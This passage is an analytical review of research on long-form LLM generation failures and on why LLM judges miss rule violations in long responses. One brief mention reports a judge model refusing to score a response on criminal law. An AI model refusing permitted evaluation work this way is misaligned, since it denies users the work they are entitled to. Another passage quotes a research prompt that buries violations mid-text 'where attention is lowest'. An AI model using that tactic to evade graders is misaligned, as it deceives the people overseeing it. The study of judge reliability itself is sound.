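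*On Stable Long-Form Generation* also links its traces to attention sinks, which are tokens at the very start of the input that attract a large share of the attention and help keep long outputs stable. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* found that the tendency to forget the prompt appeared in Pythia-160m, a very small model, between training steps 128 and 512. The first token still had at most 0.3% of the attention at step 1,000, so sinks can't have caused the forgetting initially, at least in that model.

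### Context overflow and chance

Two results in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* are evidence against context overflow as the cause of early stops. In one diary run, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after three sections and 313 tokens. The same model averaged 24,068 words when asked to write a 20,000-word novel without set chapters, so it had not run out of space in the diary run.

Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the early stops either. On a 50-section task, Qwen2.5-7B still stopped at roughly 1,300 words when the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, was 0.1. At that temperature, the software picks the most probable token almost every time.

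### Short training examples

A model learns when to end a reply from the replies in its training data. If they are all under 2,000 words, the model has never been trained to continue a reply beyond that length. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by making three training sets from 180,000 chat examples, removing all replies over 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They trained a copy of GLM-4-9B on each set and requested texts of up to 4,000 words. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

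The sets contained 72%, 98% and 99.9% of the original examples. The third set had only about 3,400 more examples than the second, but they doubled the maximum output. These limits appeared even though GLM-4-9B had seen much longer documents in its earlier training on general text. The test used only eight instructions, but the limits followed the training data so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation.

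Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 replies of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data, which raised the maximum output length to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. They scored length on a scale where 100 means the output matched the target exactly and 0 means it was less than a third of the target or more than four times it. For requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the score rose from 0 to 80.3.

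Long examples alone were not enough, however. In another run, the 6,000 added texts were web pages and other documents of the same length, each paired with an instruction that a language model had invented to match it. The resulting model still scored 0 on the longest requests. Bai and colleagues attribute this to messy source texts and instructions unlike those of real users. A model therefore seems to learn how long to write for a particular kind of request rather than one general limit.

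Other results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 24,068 words when asked for a novel without set chapters, but only 445 when asked for a 100-chapter story. Some of the novel may be padding, because *On Stable Long-Form Generation* found that 69% of three-word sequences in the unmodified model's output were repeats, though it does not say which texts it counted. The paper also found that LongWriter-8B, one of Bai and colleagues' models, was far worse at writing long lists of user profiles than the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It attributes this to a lack of such lists in LongWriter-8B's training data.

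Later work has found other ways to train models to write longer texts. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* describes one method in which models repeatedly extend their own outputs, and *LongWriter-Zero* used reinforcement learning. Both weaken a claim by Bai and colleagues that training on texts generated by existing models can't get a new model past the length limit. Bai and colleagues created their own 6,000 examples by having GPT-4o write each text one paragraph at a time.

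Short training examples explain why many models of 2024 stopped at a similar length every time, but they don't directly explain why a model that keeps writing starts using bullets in section 31. A model could learn to write 10,000 words and still follow rules unreliably at that length if its long training examples rarely included rules. Consistent with this, LongWriter-8B wrote long stories but failed VOLTBench's rules on letters, keywords and themes.

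### Copying earlier lapses

Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text. If a report contains bulleted lists, another list is a likely continuation, even if the prompt forbids lists. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this effect, called self-conditioning, directly, though with arithmetic instead of prose. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

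Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy. The more errors they put into the history, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell.

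This is better evidence of a cause than the attention traces because the researchers changed the history directly and kept the task the same. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the arithmetic task, but it may not do so in reports, because a model that writes a report in one reply may do all its reasoning before section 1.

Self-conditioning explains how a lapse spreads but not how it begins. The failed report has no bullets in its first thirty sections, which under self-conditioning should make bullets less likely in section 31. Once a list has appeared there, self-conditioning could well account for the lists in sections 32 to 40. Models can also escape it, since compliance recovered in one of McMillan's programming tasks after an early decline.

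Researchers could use a simple experiment to test directly whether one violation leads to more in a long text. They could take reports that follow a no-bullets rule through section 30, insert one bulleted list into half of them, and have the model continue all of them. If bullets were more common in section 31 of the altered reports, the inserted list would be the cause. There don't seem to be published results of such a test for a style rule in a long report.

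### Keeping count

A model has no built-in word counter, so writing the count down may help. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) gives an example where GPT-3.5 counted ten words in a seven-word sentence. When told to count the words one by one, it wrote them in a numbered list and got seven.

Writing down a count also seems to help models in longer tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a 2026 study by Pai and Xian in which models made 196 consecutive tool calls and lost track of the round number when they had to keep it implicitly. In the paper's own experiments, models wrote down a counter at every step and read it back, and they did not lose track in the same way. Inserting extra blocks of text into the input still caused far more errors in the counter than in the rest of each step.

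Song and colleagues tested whether a written count of the remaining words improves length control. They added this count to the training texts as hidden markers. With a marker every ten words, a 25-word summary starts with a marker for "two tens and five". The next marker ("two tens") comes five words later, and another follows every ten words until the count reaches zero. The trained model produces the markers itself as it writes.

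Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on news summaries that averaged about 50 words. Without a target length, it missed the length of the reference summaries by 14.8 words on average. With the target in the prompt, the error was 1.56 words, and with the markers it was 0.39. The markers helped more at lengths that were rare in training. In one data set of dialogue replies, which averaged 12 words, a target of 130 words led to an average error of 18.5 words with the target only in the prompt and 2.1 with the markers.

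The errors mostly disappear when the added markers provide the count, which supports the counting explanation. But 130 words is less than one section of the example report. The markers can also damage the text. When training replies always ended exactly at zero, one output met its target by breaking off with the single word "Any?" Song and colleagues therefore let some training texts run a word or so past zero, which made the lengths slightly less exact.

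Poor counting can't explain every structural failure. Numbered headings work as a written counter, since a model that has just written "Chapter 10" has that number in its context. Qwen2.5-7B evidently had access to both numbers when it skipped from chapter 10 to chapter 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which always stopped after two of 100 chapters, almost certainly didn't miscount.

### Forcing the structure

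GLoBo, the remedy from *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, leaves the model itself unchanged and intervenes as it writes. Before the software picks a token, it has a raw score, or logit, for each one, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose s is the logit of a token, p the number of the current section, P the number requested and τ the length of the current section so far. GLoBo makes three changes:

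- It adds a large bonus β to s for the tokens of the next section's heading, if τ has reached the target length τ_max and the last token was a full stop or line break. If no such break comes, it adds the bonus anyway at τ_max + δ, where δ is, for example, 100 tokens.
- It sets s to −∞ for the end token as long as p < P, so the model can't stop before the last section.
- It sets s to −∞ for tokens in stock closing phrases such as "I hope these...".

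Taken literally, the last rule would ban common words such as "hope" throughout a novel, so the actual software presumably blocks a phrase only after the model has started writing it.

The table shows results for the 100-chapter story. All rows except the last are for Qwen2.5-7B. Variation is the spread in length divided by the mean length.

| Method | Mean words | Chapters | Variation | Mean Length Accuracy |
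|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 445 | 10.3 | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 2,967 | 22 | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| Length constraint | 4,470 | 28 | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| GLoBo | 15,651 | 88 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| LongWriter-8B, no intervention | 6,320 | 45 | 45.4% | 31.6% |

GLoBo's texts were 35 times as long as those from unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, and variation fell by about 18%. According to the study's abstract, GLoBo increases the base model's mean length by 148% and reduces its volatility by 69%, but those percentages match a comparison with a different model, LongWriter-8B.

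GLoBo reduced the writing speed from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second on one graphics card, or 10.8%. The length of the text adds far more time, since an average story would take about 19 minutes at that speed.

Some of the other results are less certain. The study reports that GLoBo also works with three other models, but unmodified Llama 3.1 8B has a length accuracy of 48.3% in those results and 1.7% in the main results for 100 sections. In the test with 20 sections, GLoBo and LongWriter-8B have the same average number of sections (15.25), spread and length accuracy, so one row may contain copied figures.

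A judge rated the quality of GLoBo's stories at 86.7%, the same as for the unmodified model's much shorter ones. But GLoBo's results don't show why the model stops early, because the method acts on several possible causes at once. It blocks the learned habit of ending early, keeps count of sections and words for the model, and adds headings that seem to renew attention to the prompt. Researchers could separate these causes by blocking only the end token. If the model then went on to write the right chapters, the habit of stopping would be the main problem. If it fell into a loop, it probably needed the headings as well.

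The method also doesn't completely fix structure. With the end token blocked, every story should have reached chapter 100, but the average was 88. Either a limit on output length or headings that failed to appear despite the bonus could explain the shortfall. The model wrote 327 sections when asked for 500. Its score for correct Python functions was 66.8%.

### Whether forced headings help with other rules

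None of GLoBo's three changes applies to rules such as "no bulleted lists" or "formal tone throughout", though the forced headings could help indirectly. VOLTBench's rules on letters, keywords and themes each apply to particular sections, and a heading such as "Chapter 31" might lead the model to attend to the rule for chapter 31. If weak attention at the start of a section causes violations, models should follow these rules more often with GLoBo. GLoBo's scores on them would be a good test of the attention explanation, but *On Stable Long-Form Generation* doesn't appear to report them.

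Three human raters scored 100 texts from four systems for how well they followed instructions. Qwen2.5-7B got 5.2 out of 10 without GLoBo and 8.4 with it. The improvement may simply reflect the number of chapters, since a rater who sees ten of 100 chapters would probably give a low score whatever those chapters contained.

Software could enforce some prohibitions the way GLoBo blocks the end token. Setting the logit of a bullet mark to −∞ at the start of each line would prevent that kind of bullet, although the model might use dashes or numbers instead. This method can't enforce a rule on tone, because there is no fixed set of tokens to block.

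### Planning and writing in separate calls

AgentWrite, the method Bai and colleagues used to make their long training examples, can also serve as a remedy. The model first writes a plan that lists the main point and word count (200 to 1,000) of each paragraph. The software then calls the model once for each paragraph and gives it the user's instruction, the plan, the text so far and the part of the plan to write next.

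This method raised GPT-4o's maximum output from about 2,000 to about 20,000 words. The table shows its scores on requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words. GPT-4o rated the quality of its own texts.

| Method | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in one call | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite, one paragraph after another | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, all paragraphs at the same time | 87.3 | 80.9 |

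Writing the paragraphs at the same time lowered the quality, mainly because the model wrote each one without access to the rest of the text. Even when it wrote them in order, the model sometimes repeated earlier content or included too many summaries.

The plan itself may matter less than the separate calls. Bai and colleagues also trained a model to write a plan and then the whole text in a single reply. It scored 80.9 for length, compared with 78.6 for a model trained on the same texts without plans, and slightly lower for quality. But both models had already been trained to write long texts, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains from handwritten outlines in models without that training.

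Separate calls help with both stopping early and counting words, because each call asks for a short text with a small word target. They do less to keep the model's attention on the user's rules. AgentWrite's prompt puts the user's instruction before the text so far, so by the thirtieth paragraph the instruction is about as far from the new words as it would be in a single reply. Only the plan for the next paragraph comes after that text, so a ban on bullets would be close to the new words only if the plan repeated it for every paragraph. The instructions for writing the plan ask only for main points and word counts.

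### Repeating the rules

Reminders are the most direct way to bring a rule closer to the text the model is writing. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a study of long conversations, includes a reminder that restates the rule, with a request to resume following it fully in every response from then on.

In one of the study's examples, a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. At turn 17, it recommended headphones for $349. The study found that in 63% of failures on logical rules, the model similarly failed to apply a number in a rule after many turns. This pattern occurred in five of the seven models. The example alone doesn't prove that the eight-turn gap caused the violation, since GPT-5.4 might have recommended the same headphones at turn 10.

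A long report is written without user messages between sections that could carry a reminder. The software could pause after each section to insert one, or the prompt could ask the model to restate the rules before each section, with code deleting the restatements afterwards. Forty reminders of 60 tokens each would add 2,400 tokens to a report of more than 10,000.

Researchers could test why reminders work, if they do, by comparing them with neutral messages of the same length. If only the reminders reduced violations in section 31, the violations would probably be due in part to the rule's distance from the new text. If the neutral messages helped just as much, the interruption would more likely explain the improvement, perhaps because it stops the model from continuing its own pattern.

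## Why judges that read the whole response miss violations

The failed report of forty sections has bulleted lists in sections 31 to 40, although the user banned them. Suppose a developer gives the prompt and the report to a judge, asks for a score from 1 to 10, and gets a 9. One could say that the judge went by its overall impression, but that explains little, because at least four different failures lead to the same score:

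- The developer never asked about the rule. A judge that has to rate clarity and depth can ignore the bullets and still do its job.
- The judge knows the rule but doesn't find the breach in 8,000 words of text.
- The judge finds the breach, but a single score covers the whole report, and the breach is only a small part of it.
- The judge can't carry out the test. This is likely with a word limit, since language models can't reliably count 8,000 words.

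A developer can partly tell these causes apart by asking the judge whether the report contains a bulleted list. If the judge answers no, the developer can show it section 31 alone. If it finds the list there, it had failed to locate it in the full report. If it still answers no, it can't recognize a list. If the judge answers yes when given the full report, it can find the bullets, so the high score probably comes from what the developer asked or from how one score combines everything. The judge's written explanation may show which. If it mentions the bullets and the score is still 9, they counted for little. But a yes doesn't prove that the judge noticed the bullets when it scored the report, because the developer has now told it what to look for.

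### Stories with four chapters out of a hundred

The quality scores for VOLTBench's 100-chapter stories in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* seem to show a judge missing an obvious violation. DeepSeek-R1 got the highest score (93.3%) after writing about four chapters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the second highest (88.7%) after writing two. LongWriter-8B wrote 45 chapters on average and got the lowest score, 66.7%.

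However, the judge was asked to score relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience from 1 to 5, not to check the number of chapters. It was told to be as strict as possible, but also that it did not need to consider whether the response met the user's length requirements. A well-written opening can deserve high marks on most of the six criteria.

The wording doesn't fully explain the judge's scores. The judge saw the user's request, which told the model not to stop until all 100 chapters were complete. A strict reader could have marked a four-chapter story down for relevance or breadth, unless it took "length requirements" to include the number of chapters. The prompt also required a short written analysis before the scores, which could show whether the judge detected the missing chapters, but the study doesn't appear to report these analyses.

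Even a judge that noticed a violation could have lowered the score only slightly. If the percentage is the total of the six marks divided by 30, a story with the lowest possible mark for breadth and depth and full marks for everything else would get 26 out of 30, or 86.7%. GLoBo's stories, which averaged 15,651 words, also got 86.7%.

Measuring quality separately from length is reasonable, and VOLTBench also reports chapter and word counts. But its quality score doesn't measure whether the model did what the user asked.

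### What an average hides

Suppose a judge catches every violation in a report of forty sections and gives 39 of them a 9 and one a 3, because it contains a forbidden list. The average is (39 × 9 + 3) ÷ 40 = 8.85, which rounds to 9. Even if the judge gave the bad section a zero, the average would be 8.775, which also rounds to 9. In the failed report, with ten sections at 3, the average would be 7.5, but a developer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect that the report broke a ban.

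Language models may not calculate a score this way, and it is unclear how they combine the parts of a long text. But the example shows that a single score can hide a breach even when the judge has read every line correctly. The score of 8.85 is correct as a measure of average quality, but checking a ban needs a different calculation, such as taking the lowest section score, which would be 3 for both reports.

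Scores can also hide a problem by averaging over a response's qualities instead of its sections. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 questions, with and without a trivial rule such as "do not use any commas". The models mostly obeyed the rule, but their answers contained much less. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

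When GPT-4o mini then scored each of Llama's answers alone on four qualities, the combined score fell by an average of 3.5% under the rules. When it saw the answers with and without the rule side by side, the score for comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. Under a rule against bullets, numbered lists and dashes, the separate scores didn't fall, while the side-by-side score fell by 12.9%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of a comparison. Each short answer is accurate and well-formed, so a judge that isn't shown the fuller version can't detect what is missing. This is plausible, but the two methods also measured different things. If the combined score was a plain average of comprehensiveness and three other qualities that didn't change, a 3.5% fall would mean that comprehensiveness fell by about 14%. Averaging alone could then account for roughly half the gap.

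A side-by-side comparison might also exaggerate differences, but other evidence confirms that the answers lost content. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers from three models and found only about half of them in the answers written under the rules. Ten human raters, who also compared pairs, put Llama's loss of comprehensiveness at 27.0%.

Comparing answers in pairs wouldn't necessarily help judges catch broken rules. In the test of a ban on bullets and lists, GPT-4o mini rated Llama's unrestricted answer higher in 85% of pairs. If a developer asks only which of two answers is more thorough, the one that ignores the ban will often win. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to give higher scores to answers that break the rule.

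### Reading part of the text

The judge receives the whole report, but some passages may have almost no influence on its verdict. As a simple model, suppose that the judge effectively examines a random 30% of the text. It then has a 30% chance of catching a single bulleted list. If the report has twelve scattered lists, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.7¹² = 0.986).

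Lists that occur close together are easier to miss. Suppose the judge effectively examines one continuous stretch of twelve sections, which is also 30% of the report, with every such stretch equally likely. Ten of the 29 possible stretches include at least one of sections 31 to 40, so the judge has only a 34% chance of seeing any of the bullets in the failed report. If it examined each section with an independent 30% chance, it would see at least one of them 97% of the time.

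A judge could therefore do very well on a test where every bad response breaks the rule throughout, and still miss most isolated violations. The model doesn't show which parts of a response a judge is likely to neglect. Tests that hide one fact at different depths in a long document address that question more directly.

### Judging complete documents in LIFT-Bench

Goldstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whole-response judging. They checked the judges for LIFT-Bench against human labels on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, covering constraints on content, tables, lists and code samples. Human annotators judged that the response met the constraint in 227 pairs and broke it in 78.

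In the whole-response version, the judge received the user's full request, the complete document, and then a question about one constraint. In the scoped version, it received only the part of the document that the constraint applied to, and a short request replaced the full one. The short request began "I'm writing a document about" a topic, then named the section to write.

| Judge | Text it read | Violations missed (of 78) | Valid responses rejected (of 227) | Agreement with humans |
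|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 74 | 22 | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 68 | 3 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 29 | 96 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant part | 50 | 39 | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant part | 30 | 72 | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant part | 45 | 6 | 83% |

When the judges read the whole document, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 279 of the 305 pairs and Gemma accepted 292. A developer who relied on Gemma would conclude that the models met 96% of these constraints, when they actually met 74% in this sample.

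Each prompt asked about one constraint and each verdict covered only that constraint, so these misses did not happen because the judge was never asked about the constraint or because its score averaged several constraints together. The judge either failed to find the relevant text or misjudged it. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges mostly fail to find the text.

Their numbers support this only in part. When Gemma received the right passage, it still missed 45 violations, two thirds as many as before. Qwen2.5-32B's misses fell much further, from 74 to 29, but it also rejected far more pairs, 145 in all. It caught 49 violations, not many more than the 37 or so it would have caught by rejecting 145 pairs at random.

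The last column of the table is also less favorable to scoping than the headline result. A judge that accepted every pair would agree with the humans 74% of the time, and only Gemma beat that. Goldstein and colleagues instead report macro-F1, which weights violations and valid responses equally, however many there are of each. Scoping raised macro-F1 by 11 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 19 for Gemma, and every scoped judge beat both whole-document judges. Macro-F1 suits this purpose better than plain agreement because a judge that never finds a violation is useless, even if violations are rare. But it doesn't show that scoped Qwen2.5-32B rejected 42% of the valid responses.

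The sample probably exaggerates both the catches and the false alarms of the scoped Qwen2.5-32B judge. Goldstein and colleagues balanced the sample according to that judge's own verdicts, so the judge had rejected about half of the pairs. The exaggeration occurs if it rejects a smaller share of responses in normal use.

Gemma's results are more convincing. With scoping, it caught 33 violations instead of 10 and wrongly rejected only three more valid responses. LIFT-Bench uses Gemma as the judge for its published scores. Since Gemma still missed more than half of the violations in this sample, the scores for judged constraints are probably too high.

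None of the 305 pairs involves a ban. Typical violations are a paragraph that doesn't cover the required subject, or a missing or inadequate table. Deciding whether a text discusses something well enough is harder than recognizing a bullet point, so judges might catch more breaches of a simple ban. But the documents were probably much shorter than the example report, so a judge can miss most violations even when the text isn't long.

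### A shorter request or a shorter passage

With scoping, the judge no longer had to search a complete document or read a request with up to 80 constraints. Either change could have helped. A judge that reads dozens of requirements and a document that meets most of them might assess the document as a whole, even when asked about only one constraint.

The wording of the constraints may also have led judges to miss violations. In the published example, a constraint begins "The text should detail the origins of" the championships, without naming a section. The user's request lists it under the section on history. A judge that has the whole document but doesn't look up which section the constraint belongs to may accept a sentence from another section, because the document as a whole does cover the subject. The human annotators had only the relevant part, so they would mark that response as a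 violation.

Goldstein and colleagues tested two smaller changes. They gave the judge the full section around a table or list instead of the table or list alone, and they added the grading scale to the prompt. Neither change moved macro-F1 by more than one point. This suggests that a little extra text does no harm, but a section is only a small part of the document.

Two more versions would separate the effects. In one, the judge would get the full request but only the relevant passage. In the other, it would get the short request and the complete document, with the section named in the question. If the first version worked about as well as full scoping, the main problem would be finding the passage. If the second did, the main problem would be the long request. With software that already extracts sections, the comparison would need only a few hundred more calls to each judge and no new human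 labels. There don't seem to be published results of such a comparison.

A developer can shorten the request for any response, but can extract the right passage only if the response has headings or some other structure that software can recognize.

### Telling the judge what to look for

If judges missed violations only because nobody asked them to check, adding the criteria to the prompt would fix the problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using texts about as long as the example report. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,966 outputs that average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words. They compared judges' decisions with those of experts who had scored, ranked or checked the same texts.

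The judges' agreement with the experts was low, averaging 56% across 32 combinations of judge and prompt and reaching 67% for the best one. Most of the tasks required the judge to pick the same one of two texts as the experts, so a coin toss would get half of these right if there were no ties. Ties make the comparison less exact, because a judge that gives both texts the same score is counted as wrong unless the experts also considered them equal.

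Adding a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, had mixed effects. The table shows the average agreement of eight judges.

| Texts and what was judged | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, as plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports, with their original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% |
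| Clinical reviews, insight | 51.6% | 47.6% |

The rubric made almost no difference on two other tasks, creative writing and checking final answers. The results for scientific surveys are the most interesting because the texts were the same in both rows. Criteria helped judges assess how a survey was organized but made them worse at assessing what it contained, possibly because a judge can check structure against a list more easily than it can check whether the content is right.

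The benchmark measures agreement on quality, not whether judges detect broken rules, so it doesn't show how often a judge would miss a bullet. But it suggests that spelling out the criteria isn't always enough when the judge still has to read the whole text.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about simulation software and related topics, with only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge may have averaged over the response, so that many competent pages outweighed the failure to answer the question, or it may have missed that failure.

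In another example, the same judge, Qwen3-Max, lacked the knowledge to do the test. The user asked about a new communication method called Streamable HTTP, but the response, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and scored the response 8.85, while the humans scored it 5.37. Showing the judge a shorter passage wouldn't have corrected this mistake.

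Length had no consistent effect on agreement. Chen and colleagues divided each of their six data sets into quarters by length. For four of the stronger judges, agreement generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest in three data sets. It peaked near the second quarter in a fourth, showed no decline in creative writing, and had no clear pattern in the clinical reviews. Longer texts may also cover harder subjects, so length may not have caused the declines.

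Occasionally the text, reference material and rubric together were too long for the judge's input, or the judge refused to score a response about criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted both as wrong answers, so some of the errors were not errors of judgment. Judges also contradicted themselves when the order of two texts changed. GPT-4o mini did so for 78.7% of pairs of creative texts, and Kimi K2.6 for 10.6%. Developers who compare pairs to avoid the weakness of single scores therefore need to run each comparison in both orders.

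### Counting as a judge

A judge may miss a violation even when it is asked the right question and reads the whole response. For example, if a report has 6,800 words and the minimum is 7,200, the judge has to estimate the length to within about 6% to notice the shortfall. Like the model that wrote the report, it has no built-in word counter.

Seeing the requested length in the prompt may also make a judge more likely to miss a length violation. In LIFEBENCH, the test of length instructions, when models stated their own word count, the number was usually closer to the target than the real count was. A judge could make the same mistake and approve a report of the wrong length because the prompt mentions 8,000 words. Showing the judge only the relevant passage doesn't help when the limit applies to the whole report, but code can count the words instantly.

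Other rules also require counting. To check that every fifth section has a table, a judge that reads the full report has to number the sections, pick out the eight that need a table and look for one in each. It could recognize every table and still lose count of the sections.

### Short answers and false alarms

Judges can be very good at finding violations under easier conditions. *SEQUOR*, the benchmark of long conversations, tested four judges on 500 combinations of a constraint and a task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each, one that followed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. The judges caught between 98.1% and 98.8% of the deliberate violations.

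They made more mistakes on answers that followed the rule, confirming only 84.9% to 91.1% of them. So these judges were too strict, while the judges that read complete documents in the LIFT-Bench study were far too lenient. Both groups judged one constraint at a time, which makes it unlikely that language models are simply reluctant to report violations.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. The answers in *SEQUOR* were replies to a single question, and the judge had no long document to search. A model that has to break a rule on purpose also tends to break it openly, often throughout the answer. If a rule requires a snarky tone, for example, a polite answer violates it in every sentence. In the simple model of partial reading, even a judge that examines only 30% of a text would catch about 99% of such cases. *SEQUOR* had also removed constraints on which judges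 often disagreed, so only fairly clear rules remained.

The false alarms may be less common than they appear. The researchers labeled the answers on the assumption that GPT-5.2 did as it was told, and they checked only some of them by hand. If it sometimes broke a rule it was told to follow, the judges were right to reject those answers. The overall figures also don't show how well the judges did on number limits, one of the four types of constraint.

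False alarms can be as damaging as misses in a banned-word test. Zhang (2026) asked models to work out the laws of invented worlds from descriptions of what happens there, in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. In a world where force is proportional to velocity, the models had to avoid words such as "velocity", "mass" and "Newton" in the entire response. Inflected forms counted as violations, as did naming a banned concept just to deny that it applied. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every response. The procedure stopped at the first failure, so a judge that reported a banned word that wasn't there could fail a correct set of laws.

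A judge may confuse a word with a related idea and report that a response uses "velocity" when it only describes how fast something moves. A string search for the words and their inflected forms would avoid such false reports. The judge is still useful for the other criteria in this test, such as whether the proposed laws explain all the observations.

Zhang also had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all strong models of 2026, review their own work and identify any step that contained an error. In each of the three worlds he tested, they wrongly reported no error in at least two thirds of the trials that had one. The task resembles whole-response judging because the model gets several pages and a general question. But a model that misunderstood the observations at the start would probably misunderstand them again during the review, so the failures don't show that it overlooked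 anything in the text.

People reviewed the two judges' disagreements in any round where these exceeded 25%. Zhang found that the judges' reliability in one world didn't carry over to another, so checking one set of responses may not be enough. Reviewing disagreements also can't catch errors that both judges make. If both judges tended to accept whole documents, as the LIFT-Bench judges did, they would miss mostly the same violations, and no person would review those responses.

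## Whether a violation's position affects its detection

A judge may miss the bulleted lists in sections 31 to 40 of the failed report because they come late. It might, for example, form its opinion in the first few sections and check the rest less closely. It may also miss them for reasons that apply equally to lists in sections 1 to 10, such as being asked a question that never mentions the rule. To show that lateness matters, researchers have to put the same violation in different places and test whether judges catch it less often when it comes later.

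Some researchers assume that position matters. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to write a good response with hidden violations of a scoring guide. The model must avoid the very beginning and end of the text and bury each violation in the middle of complex sentences or dense paragraphs, "where attention is lowest". If this assumption is right, violations at the end of a text are fairly easy to notice, and the failed report's bullets all fall in its last quarter.

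### Errors planted in long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* includes the test that best isolates position. The researchers picked 100 prompts at random from their benchmark, excluding math problems because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 answered each prompt at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of the answer, and a similar but true or harmless sentence at the same place in another copy. A reward model was right if it preferred the second copy. Without the matching sentence, it could have succeeded by choosing the smoother text.

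The test has 7,200 pairs. This total fits a design in which a 1,000-token answer yields one pair, a 2,000-token answer yields two, and so on up to eight, with a single error in a different place each time. The calculation would be 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 kinds of error = 7,200. Each combination of length, position and kind of error would then have 100 pairs, and the margin of error for its accuracy would be up to 10 points.

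The researchers tested only two models. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which writes its verdict as text. The other was a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. It is a *sequence classifier*, a language model with an added layer that outputs a score.

GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It caught errors at the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle. In 2023, Liu and colleagues described the same pattern in models using information from long inputs and called it "lost in the middle". The classifier was steadier across lengths and did best on errors near the end, so neither model was worst at late errors.

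GPT-4o did better at the ends, which is also evidence against the simple model in which a judge examines one random stretch of twelve sections. Such a judge would catch a list in section 20 about 41% of the time and a list in section 40 only 3% of the time, because few such stretches reach the end.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o read both copies in a pair in one prompt or scored them separately. The main benchmark used both methods, and GPT-4o's accuracy there was 60.9% when it chose the best answer from a single prompt and 41.1% when it scored each answer separately. If it read both copies in one prompt, an error at the end of the first copy was near the middle of its input. If it scored them separately, two almost identical copies may often have received the same score, which the main benchmark counts as a failure.

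These two models are also a poor guide to current judges. GPT-4o ranked last of the 22 models in the benchmark's main table, and the Skywork model ranked 17th. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, scored above 74%.

The benchmark's broader conclusion, that reward models do much worse on long responses, depends on which other benchmark is used for comparison. One model scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench and 72.7% on the long responses, but the original has models choose between two responses, while most of the new test has them choose among four. RewardBench 2 has shorter responses and also mostly offers four choices, and the 22 models averaged only about 1.5 points higher on it than on the long responses.

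### Why a classifier might favor the end

The researchers suggest that the classifier's preference comes from its training. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Because the prompt comes first, the two texts differ only in their later part, so training could teach the classifier to concentrate there.

They offer this only as a possibility and did not test it. In a separate experiment, they trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of responses, divided into four groups by length. Classifiers performed about equally well regardless of which group they were trained on, while generative models, the type GPT-4o belongs to, tended to do better after training on longer texts. But this experiment varied the length of the training texts, not where in the text the two responses differed.

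The explanation could account for a classifier that attends more to the response than to the prompt, but not for one that attends more to the end of the response, because two responses usually differ from their first sentences on. Another possible explanation is that text near the end has more influence because these classifiers usually compute their score from the model's internal state at the last token.

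Researchers could test the first explanation by training a classifier on pairs that differ only in their opening paragraphs. If the explanation is right, the classifier should do best on early errors. They could test the second by adding the same neutral paragraphs to the end of both texts in each pair. If closeness to the last token matters, errors that were near the end should become harder to catch.

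### Harder errors in some places

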